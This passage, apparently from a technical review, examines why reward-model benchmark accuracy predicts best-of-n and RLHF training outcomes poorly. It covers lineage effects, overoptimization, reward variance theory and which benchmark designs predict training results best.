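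Best-of-n performance does not reveal the lineage problem. The three Llama-based models are the best of the 17 at picking answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, yet they fail to train that same policy. So they can recognise its better answers, at least before training begins. Models 16 and 17 are rather weak at best-of-n, which suggests that part of their problem is ordinary inaccuracy on the relevant kinds of prompts. However, model 9 is even weaker at best-of-n and still trains a good policy.

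Lineage has a narrow meaning in this experiment, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training. Even closely related models can apparently be a poor match. The experiment can't show whether more distantly related models are worse, because the team used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, which excluded those based on Qwen or Gemma, among others.

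The Arena experiment doesn't show the same effect. Its policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family, brought no gain, while InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, brought a clear one. The training method may explain why the effect didn't appear, since the reward models in that experiment scored only answers by the untrained policy. But these nine reward models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is a weak test of lineage. The evidence for a lineage effect comes from three reward models, one policy and one algorithm. More generally, a reward model may suit one policy and not another, and there are also theoretical reasons to think so.

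### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to train their own reward model with the data and training settings of the top model on a leaderboard, rather than download that model. They also advise starting that training from a model in the policy's lineage.

Comparing models 2, 13 and 14 directly tests this advice, because they share a recipe. Models 13 and 14 start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while model 2 starts from the policy. Model 2 scores four to five points lower on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it finishes about five points higher.

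The results support the advice about lineage much better than the idea that a high-scoring recipe is worth copying. Models 4 and 7 use a simpler recipe, with only the Tulu data, and score eight to nine points lower on RewardBench 2 than model 2, but the policies trained with them are about as good. If the plateau holds in other setups, a developer needs a competent recipe and a suitable starting model, and the last ten points on the benchmark matter little for PPO, though they may still help with best-of-n. The advice also works only if the developers of the leading reward model have published their data and settings.

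### Newer policies and other algorithms

As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the 17-model experiment with a policy that has more than 8 billion parameters or is a reasoning model. Several smaller or different experiments test parts of the result.

In the closest study of reasoning models, the Libra paper by Zhou and colleagues, reward models with higher accuracy on the Libra benchmark led to better results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Seven reward models marked answers by two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, as right or wrong without seeing the solution. Each reasoning model then learned by DPO from pairs of one answer marked right and one marked wrong. Training with the most accurate reward model, Libra-RM-32B-MATH, raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on the 2025 problems from 39.2% to 43.3%.

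This was an unusually favourable test for a benchmark. Most of the Libra benchmark's items use problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, the same two competitions used to evaluate the trained policies. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the two policies, also generated a fifth of the benchmark's answers. A developer can rarely test a reward model on the same problems and policy, so the result is weak evidence about general benchmarks. But it shows that differences in accuracy can carry over into training when the benchmark closely matches the task.

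*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It also uses 17 reward models and Tulu 3 8B SFT, but with GRPO and prompts in many languages. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. The plateau in the PPO experiment may not appear on every kind of task, since one that flat would have left little variation here for any benchmark to predict.

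General benchmarks also predicted training results poorly for a newer policy. *R-Align* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with several generative reward models and compared the results with each reward model's accuracy. The Pearson correlations were 0.38 for RewardBench 2, 0.37 for HelpSteer3 and 0.22 for the PPE human votes. The reward models all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so their accuracies differed too little to predict much. The negative correlation with RewardBench 2 in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* came from policies with only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

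The most recent experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), compares generative reward models that give only a verdict with ones that reason first. Each was used to train Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters to write stories, through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers and the reward model chooses the better one. The reasoning reward models were more accurate at every size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only reward model reached the higher peak.

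The length of training can also change which reward model looks better. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B reasoning reward model, raising its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, then trained one policy with this version and another with the original. The policy trained with the more accurate version peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. The other policy peaked lower but was rated 542 at that step. Comparing the best checkpoints, as Malik and colleagues did in their PPO experiment, would favour the more accurate reward model here, while comparing the policies at the end of training would favour the original.

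These ratings come from a language model, not from people. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32B evaluator on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs of human-written stories. The evaluator was a verdict-only model trained by the same method as the verdict-only reward models, so it may share some of their preferences. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether human readers would also prefer the stories from models trained with the less accurate reward models.

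## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse language model?

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which comparisons the reward model gets wrong, or how often the policy writes answers like the ones in those comparisons. If a reward model's errors were purely random, none of this would matter, and the most accurate reward model would also train the best policy.

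### Independent noise

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward, meaning how good the answer really is, plus random noise that has nothing to do with the answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out what follows if both parts are normally distributed. Let s be the standard deviation of the true reward and e that of the noise. The correlation between the score and the true reward is then

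ρ = s / √(s² + e²)

For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in score and the difference in true reward are also normally distributed, and they have the same correlation ρ. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. A standard result for normal variables gives the probability of this:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ) / π

Wen and colleagues leave the accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but this closed form is equivalent.

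Selecting answers with high scores partly means selecting answers whose scores are too high by chance. If an answer scores c points above average, its true reward is on average only ρ² × c above average, so ρ² is the share of the apparent gain that is real. A developer may care more about the real gain as a share of what perfect selection from the same answers would achieve, which is ρ.

| Accuracy | ρ | Real share of the apparent gain (ρ²) | Share of the gain from perfect selection (ρ) |
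|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% | 31% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% | 95% |

Suppose a reward model has 75% accuracy and its noise is as large as the spread of true quality, which is 1. In best-of-16, the winning answer's score is on average 2.5 above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.25 above the mean. A perfect reward model would pick an answer 1.77 above the mean.

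In this model, reward models differ only in how much noise they have. One with less noise is more accurate on every benchmark and gives better results downstream, so rankings could disagree only because of sampling error. The observed disagreements therefore point to errors that aren't independent noise. If the noise varied by domain, so that a reward model was precise about chat and erratic about code, that would explain some of the disagreement between benchmarks. It would not easily explain how the Llama-based reward models in the PPO experiment were the best at choosing among a policy's answers yet failed to train that policy.

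### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer on average. It would if the noise were independent and normal, though the improvement would be smaller than it looked. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each smaller model, with best-of-n and with PPO.

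The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even though the small reward model's own score kept rising. Overoptimization is the point where raising the reward model's score further lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues observe that independent normal noise alone could not have caused the fall.

They mainly blame answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers are always better in that data. The reward model may learn to reward length itself, and optimization then pushes the policy towards answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. A benchmark with answers of ordinary length won't reveal this error, so the reward model can still have high accuracy on it.

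Simple formulas fit the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy's answers have moved from the original policy's. Then

- gold reward with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)
- gold reward with PPO = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how much the gold reward gains from light optimization, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results at n = 60,000.

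If two reward models differ in both α and β, which one is better depends on how hard the developer optimizes. For example, suppose an invented reward model X has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and another, Y, has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. At d = 1, or about best-of-6, X leads by 0.75 to 0.70. At d = 2, or roughly best-of-150, Y leads by 1.2 to 1.0. X peaks at d = 2, while Y can still improve with further optimization.

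Gao and colleagues saw no such conflict as their reward models grew, because β fell with size and larger models were more robust. They suspected that any two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, but found only weak evidence for this.

Wen and colleagues later found evidence against a similar idea. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on data with a different share of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. Accuracy was a useful guide to results, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But pairs of gold and trained reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently under best-of-n. The gold reward hardly declined when the gold model had been trained on clean labels, but it fell noticeably with nearly every other reward model when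 15% of the gold model's training labels had been flipped.

Overoptimization can thus explain why an accurate reward model produces a bad policy after long training, but not why some accurate reward models bring little improvement from the start.

### Why the size of the differences matters

Policy-gradient training uses the scores themselves as well as their order. The simplest kind of policy has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer, and a higher logit means a higher probability. One exact gradient step changes each logit by

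step size × probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

The term in brackets is the answer's advantage. If the reward model gives all the answers almost equal scores, the advantages are close to zero and the policy barely changes, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt. Reward model A puts them in the right order with tiny differences, and reward model B gets one of the three pairs wrong. With a step size of 1, the logits change as follows:

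| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score from A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Score from B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in logit with A | −0.003 | +0.0015 | +0.0015 |
| Change in logit with B | −0.036 | −0.048 | +0.084 |

For example, A's average score is 0.505, so it raises the logit of answer 3 by 0.1 × (0.52 − 0.505) = 0.0015. The policy's average true reward starts at 0.25. To estimate how much it changes, we multiply each answer's probability by its change in logit and by its true reward minus 0.25, then add up the products. The average true reward rises by about 0.000675 with A and 0.0081 with B. This approximation is close when the step is small.

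B raises the true reward 12 times as fast as A, even though its accuracy is 67% and A's is 100%. B's mistake does reduce this gain, because it lowers the probability of answer 2, which is better than average. But B raises the probability of the best answer and lowers that of the worst much faster than A does.

### The variance theorem

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over a policy's answers to a prompt. It is the average squared distance between each score and the policy's average score, with each answer weighted by its probability. In the example, it is 0.000045 for A and 0.0804 for B, almost 1,800 times as large.

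Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance makes policy-gradient training slow. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts for the policy before training. The time until the policy's average reward has risen by a given amount is at least

C / V^(1/3)

This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score. C depends on the size of the rise, the penalty for moving away from the original policy, the maximum length of an answer, and how strongly the network's parameters affect its output. If V is 1,000 times smaller and C stays the same, the minimum time is ten times as long.

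Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small, but a small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training starts. The new step in the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy stays in a flat region for a long time.

The theorem gives only a minimum time, so it implies that low variance is bad but not that high variance is good. A reward model whose scores are widely spread but wrong will quickly change the policy in the wrong direction.

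From this, Razin and colleagues derive that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The inaccurate one scores a single very good answer far above all others and ranks nearly all the rest in reverse order. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate logit for each answer, like the one in the example, and shows only that such reward models exist. At almost every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others don't.

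Variance has no such effect on best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A would pick the best of any set of answers, whether its scores differ by 0.01 or by 100. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than it predicts PPO results.

### Testing the variance theorem

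In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model, with RLOO. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of training prompts whose answers came from the policy itself rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset.

They also made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. This preserves every ranking, so its accuracy is 100%, but leaves almost no difference between the scores on those prompts.

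| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
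| *Gold reward itself* | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the shrunken gold reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. Even the unchanged gold reward did worse than one of the imperfect models during the first couple of passes through the data. The imperfect models' advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner with them and could even fall. Accuracy therefore still matters, but it affects the final result more than the speed of early improvement.

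After one pass, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward across the six reward models. The correlation for accuracy was −0.51 on the UltraFeedback answers and −0.28 on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so either property could explain their results. Only the shrunken gold reward separates the two, and no developer would build a reward model like that. In the table, accuracy on answers from other language models, the measure most like a benchmark's, ranks the five almost in reverse. Its Spearman correlation is −0.90 with both variance and accuracy on the policy's answers.

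A further experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest but had the highest reward variance for every policy. As the theory predicts, the reward it assigned rose the most in training. The gold reward did not show the same gain, because RM-Gemma-2B is too inaccurate.

### Normalising the scores

Variance depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without adding any information. It may not speed up training either, since the usual optimizer, Adam, largely cancels a constant factor. Razin and colleagues therefore put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts.

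The policy learns which answer is better only from differences between answers to the same prompt, but this common scale also includes differences between prompts. The gold reward's variance of 0.256 means that about a quarter of its spread was within prompts. The rest came from some prompts scoring higher overall than others.

The team repeated the experiment on the smaller Pythia-1B, this time dividing each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts. The variances calculated on the original scale still tracked the results. This supports variance as a predictor but weakens the case that it is the cause, because the new division gives all the reward models the same average variance. The theorem therefore gives them the same minimum time, apart from differences in C. Something else must explain their different results, such as accuracy on the policy's answers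 or, for the shrunken gold reward, the half of the prompts that still carried almost no signal.

Normalising separately for each prompt changes the argument more. The original form of GRPO does this by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. In the three-answer example, A's scores are the true rewards multiplied by 0.02 and shifted by 0.5, so after normalisation they have the same effect as the true rewards. A now raises the true reward about 3.5 times as fast as B, whereas before it was 12 times slower. The shrunken gold reward would also behave almost exactly like the original.

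So the most striking examples of an accurate reward model training a language model slowly depend on an algorithm that doesn't normalise rewards per prompt, such as RLOO as Razin and colleagues used it.

Normalisation leaves two problems. When the real differences between answers are tiny, it enlarges the reward model's errors along with them. It also can't create a difference between identical scores. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to all others, and the policy produces the excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts. Only about 0.16% of groups of 16 answers will contain it. In all other groups the scores are identical, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

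### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Variance depends on all the scores together. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by some of the same Princeton researchers, examines instead how a single wrong score affects training. The effect again follows from the rule that an answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

| Wrong score | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|
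| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can move towards the bad answer |
| A bad answer that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Benign, unless it is the best answer: it loses probability whatever the exact score |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign: the score hardly enters the update |
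| A mediocre answer that the policy often writes gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

Ranking accuracy counts all of these as equally bad whenever they put a pair in the wrong order.

The proof of the claim about rare answers covers only a limited training time. The longer the training, the rarer an answer has to be for the claim to hold, and the required probability shrinks exponentially with time. An overrated answer that is harmless in a short run can therefore ruin a long one. This makes the claim consistent with overoptimization, in which the policy finds and exploits flaws that were rare at first.

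The beneficial error is the most surprising case. Suppose a policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 93% of the time and a bad one 6% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the same values as in the researchers' simulation. The policy's average reward is 0.694, so the best answer has an advantage of 0.306 and the mediocre one an advantage of 0.106. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives 0.003 and 0.099. The mediocre answer's logit therefore rises 32 times as fast, because the policy writes that answer so much more often.

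The policy therefore first concentrates on the mediocre answer, and the best answer's probability falls. Solving the equations for this example shows that probability dropping to roughly 0.13% before it recovers. By then nearly all the policy's answers have the same reward, so the gradient is tiny and recovery is very slow.

Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the same reward as the bad one. Only the best answer then has a positive advantage, and its probability rises from the beginning, reaching 50% in less than a hundredth of the time it takes with the true rewards. This reward model would score lower on a benchmark because it fails to prefer the mediocre answer to the bad one.

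The stall happens because the reward variance collapses during training, as the policy concentrates on one answer, not because the variance is low at the start. In this example the true rewards have the higher initial variance, 0.184 against 0.040, so a developer who measured reward variance before training would have expected the opposite result.

### How far the stall theorem reaches

The paper's main theorem is that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the best answer has initial probability p, training on the true rewards takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), and training with the beneficial error takes at most another constant times p^(−1).

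The guaranteed difference grows without limit as p shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly, increasing only about threefold when the best answer becomes a million times rarer. These are worst-case bounds, and the real gap can be much larger, as in the example.

The theorem rests on several simplifications:

- The policy is a linear softmax policy. It computes each answer's logit as a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, whereas a language model is a deep network that writes one token at a time.
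- Training uses exact gradients, as if the policy could consider every possible answer at each step. In practice it learns from a few samples and may never see a very rare answer. The researchers found similar stalls in simulations with sampled gradients.
- There is only one prompt, so learning on one prompt can't help or hurt on another.
- The answers in the main theorem have no features in common, so raising one answer's logit leaves the others unchanged.

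The last assumption matters most for language models, because similar answers tend to become more or less likely together. The paper also analyses this case and finds that if the mediocre and best answers have similar features, learning the mediocre one makes the best one more likely too, so training need not stall. If they are extremely similar, training may reach the best answer only if the mediocre one gets a decent score, in which case the "beneficial" error does harm. If their features oppose each other, the stall is worse and may never end.

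An experiment shows that stalls also occur with a real language model. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. An answer counted as correct only if it met both. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both.

When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas with the stricter reward it could learn both. When the two constraints were initially about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with very unequal constraints, however, the half points worked and the stricter reward failed, so the theory doesn't reliably predict which design is better. Still, the stalls occurred with GRPO, which suggests that normalising the scores doesn't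 prevent them.

### One ranking for every policy

Whether a reward model's error is harmful, benign or beneficial depends on how often the policy writes the misscored answer and on the policy's average score. Reward variance also depends on the policy. Two developers with different policies can therefore need different reward models, even if they agree on what a good answer is.

In the three-answer example, a small change in the policy is enough to change which reward model is better. Suppose the probability of the best answer is 1% instead of 10%, and the probability of answer 2 is 39% instead of 30%, while the reward models' scores stay the same. A still raises the true reward slowly, but B now lowers it at first, because the best answer is so rare that B's preference for answer 1 over answer 2 has a larger effect. B is therefore the better choice for the original policy and A for the new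 one, at least early in training. Ranking the two by variance would also fail, because B's variance is far higher in both cases.

Razin and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct two reward models and two groups of policies that start with the same average true reward. Each reward model trains a different group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, because it singles out an excellent answer that only one group writes with any frequency. In their experiment with the four public reward models, which one increased gold reward the most also depended on which Pythia or Llama-3.2 model was the starting policy. The lineage effect in the PPO experiment might be another example of a mismatch between reward model and policy, although it could have other causes.

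A ranking of reward models made without considering the policy therefore can't be right for every policy. If reward model A is better for one policy and B for another, any fixed order of the two is wrong for one of those policies. More test items or cleaner labels can't change this. With best-of-n, a perfect reward model would be the best choice for every policy, but the order of two imperfect ones can still depend on which policy produced the answers they score.

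The theory doesn't establish how often such reversals happen among the reward models that developers choose between. Some rankings are reliable in practice. For example, a reward model trained on mostly flipped labels is unlikely to suit any developer. To rank closer candidates, a benchmark would need some information about the policy, such as the average score of its answers. Harm-aware accuracy uses that average to decide which ranking errors to count.

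## Which benchmark designs and metrics predict training results best?

Reward model benchmarks can differ in their prompts, the source of their right and wrong answers, the number of answers per prompt and the metric. Researchers can test which of these differences matter by changing one at a time and checking how well the new scores predict best-of-n or training results. One team did this with simulated preferences and another with mathematics problems. Other teams changed the metric and left the items mostly the same.

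### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues also used their simulation, in which ten reward models with partly flipped labels take turns as the gold reward, to compare benchmark designs. The policy is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same 2,733 RewardBench prompts serve to measure accuracy and to test the results of best-of-n and PPO. The team expresses each result as a share of what the gold reward itself would have achieved with the same settings:

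(gold reward after using the tested model − gold reward before) / (gold reward after using the gold model − gold reward before)

If the policy starts at 0.2, reaches 0.5 with the tested reward model and would reach 0.8 with the gold reward, the result is 0.5.

The baseline for the comparisons is accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, which had correlations of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also looked at where the most accurate of the nine reward models ranked on best-of-n and PPO results. They averaged 1 divided by its rank, which gives 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a model chosen at random.

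These figures are probably higher than a developer could expect, because real reward models also differ in lineage, training data and how much they favor long answers. The simulation leaves out these differences, so it can't show the value of a benchmark that detects a bias towards length. It is more useful for comparing designs under controlled conditions.

### Prompts

Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o replace a growing share of the benchmark prompts, either by rephrasing them or by writing new ones in the same category, while the policies still received the original prompts. With PPO, the Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy results fell steadily as the share of rephrased prompts grew. With best-of-n, the correlation was less sensitive to rephrasing.

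Wen and colleagues also compared accuracy in each RewardBench category with results in each category. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics items had a correlation of 0.61 with results, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in the other categories. With PPO, mathematics accuracy had a correlation of just 0.15 with mathematics results, lower than any other category's, although code accuracy was still the best predictor of code results (0.53). They suggest that different types of prompt influence one another in PPO because the prompts all change the same policy.

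In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, experiments with real reward models also showed that accuracy on examples from the training set predicted the results of policy-gradient training markedly better than accuracy on RewardBench 2. A developer with a set of training prompts can therefore probably learn more from a few hundred labelled pairs of responses to those prompts than from a public leaderboard.

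### Who wrote the answers, and how good they are

Since a reward model's errors matter only on answers that the policy writes, a benchmark made of the policy's own answers should predict training better. Wen and colleagues tested this by replacing RewardBench's answers with answers from a single language model:

| Source of the answers | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
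| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, the policy itself | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Testing reward models on the policy's own answers gave the lowest correlation with best-of-n results and the highest with PPO results. The lead in PPO was 0.04, no larger than the spread between repeated samples, so using the policy's answers did not consistently help. The best-of-n result is surprising, because the reward model judges only the policy's answers there. In PPO, the untrained policy's answers may soon be out of date, because training changes what the policy writes.

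The quality of the answers had a clearer effect. Wen and colleagues collected many answers to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward and built test sets with preferred and rejected answers from chosen ranks. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the preferred answers were middling and the rejected ones poor, and PPO results when the preferred answers were among the best and the rejected ones middling. The team attributes this to PPO pushing the policy further, so that the reward model spends more of the run comparing good answers with very good ones. If so, pairs of answers from a strong language model and a much weaker one, like many of RewardBench's chat pairs, would be of little use for predicting PPO results.

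### Right and wrong answers that look alike

RewardBench's mathematics items pair a human solution with a wrong one by GPT-4. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical language models, explains that human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones, which may partly explain why reward models score above 95% on these pairs. RewardMATH (2024) was an early attempt to remove this difference. It has GPT-4 rewrite the human solution and compares it with nine wrong ones. According to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), RewardMATH uses problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and solutions from 14 language models. Most reward models got about 30% of the items right or fewer, where guessing would give 10%.

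A low score shows that a benchmark is hard, but doesn't show that the benchmark predicts training results. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), including six of RewardMATH's creators, studied prediction in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They built 16 benchmark designs from MATH500 and tested 14 public reward models on each. Five of the 14 are process reward models, which score every step of a solution. The team used all 14 to pick the best of 64 answers, and ten of them to train the policy MetaMATH-Mistral-7B with PPO.

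The table shows how well eleven of the designs predict the share of MATH500 problems solved. Each value is r², the squared Pearson correlation, calculated from the published scores. It is the share of the variation in results that a straight-line fit on the benchmark scores accounts for.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | r², best-of-64 | r², PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4 without preference training | One pair | 0.03 | 0.00 |
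| Human | One, from a random model | One pair | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from Gemma 2 27B | One pair | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from Qwen1.5 7B | One pair | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | One pair | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from random models | Must beat all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Must beat all | 0.94 | 0.67 |
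| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Must beat all | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average of nine pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | All right beat all wrong | 0.94 | 0.74 |

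The first row is RewardBench's design, the seventh is close to RewardMATH's and the ninth is RM-Bench's.

The second and fifth rows differ only in the wording of the right answers. Rewriting the human solutions raises r² from 0.26 to 0.83 for best-of-64 and from 0.09 to 0.73 for PPO. The human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model's length bias can decide which answer it scores higher in the original pairs. A small reward model from OpenAssistant gets 95.1% of the pairs in RewardBench's design right, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gets 66.4%. But best-of-64 solves 26.2% of the problems with the OpenAssistant model and 52.8% with Qwen's. Rewriting only the right answers lowers the OpenAssistant model's score from 95.1% to 20.2%.

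Benchmarks also predict training results better when their wrong answers come from several language models. When the wrong answers all come from one model, the quality of the predictions depends on which model it is, and both examples in the table do worse than a random mixture. For PPO, three styles of one wrong answer give an r² of 0.13, compared with 0.74 for answers from three models. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to how little the restyled versions differ in content. RM-Bench's style variants can still reveal a style bias, as intended, but they add little information about mathematical judgement.

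The evidence for these large differences is limited. The benchmark and the downstream test use the same 500 problems. For best-of-64, the design with nine averaged pairs has an r² of 0.87 on MATH500 but 0.75 on translated problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. The PPO results range only from 26.0% to 30.2%, and each has a standard error of about 2 points. These results are precise enough to distinguish an r² of 0.09 from 0.73, but not 0.74 from 0.83.

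Kim and colleagues then applied the design with nine averaged pairs to code and safety, to see how well it predicted the best-of-16 results of nine reward models. For code, it predicted them better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, its scores had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with the results, while RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation. The linear relation for safety wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because a language model did the grading. They didn't test training in either domain.

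### More answers per prompt

Both teams recommend using more answers per prompt, which allows more comparisons. Wen and colleagues found that going from two answers to five raised the correlation of accuracy with results from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, but both gains are smaller than the spread between samples. The choice of metric for the five answers also made little difference. Rank correlations, measures from search engine research and the quality of the top-scored answer all had correlations between 0.65 and 0.69. The exception was calibration error, which compares a reward model's predicted probabilities with how often it is right and had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06.

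It is fairer to compare benchmarks with the same total number of answers. When Wen and colleagues did this, they found it generally better to have more answers per prompt than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the benchmark grew. They then held the amount of labelling constant, measured by the number of noisy pairwise judgements needed to sort the answers. Extra answers per prompt still helped with best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant advantage for PPO.

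The mathematics results fit this pattern. As the number of wrong answers increases from one to three to nine, r² for best-of-64 rises from 0.83 to 0.92 to 0.94, while r² for PPO goes from 0.73 to 0.74 to 0.67. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and nine reward models, the PPO figures are 0.62, 0.70 and 0.68. Comparing one right answer with many wrong ones therefore makes a benchmark more like best-of-n and a better predictor of it. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect that it also makes the benchmark a better predictor of training results, and a developer who uses PPO would do better to work on matching the style of the answers.

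### The degree of overoptimization

Kim and colleagues designed their benchmarks with an intermediate target in mind, which they call the degree of overoptimization. For each reward model, they calculated best-of-n results for up to 1,024 answers per problem and fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had proposed. The fitted curve shows the gain in true reward as selection gets stronger. If f is the curve when the true reward picks the answers and g is the curve when the tested reward model picks them, then

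degree of overoptimization = area between f and g / area under f

A value of 0 means the tested reward model picks as well as the true reward does, and a value of 1 means roughly that its picks gain nothing. When the true reward is correctness, Skywork's process reward model scores 0.42 and the OpenAssistant model scores 0.99 on answers from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

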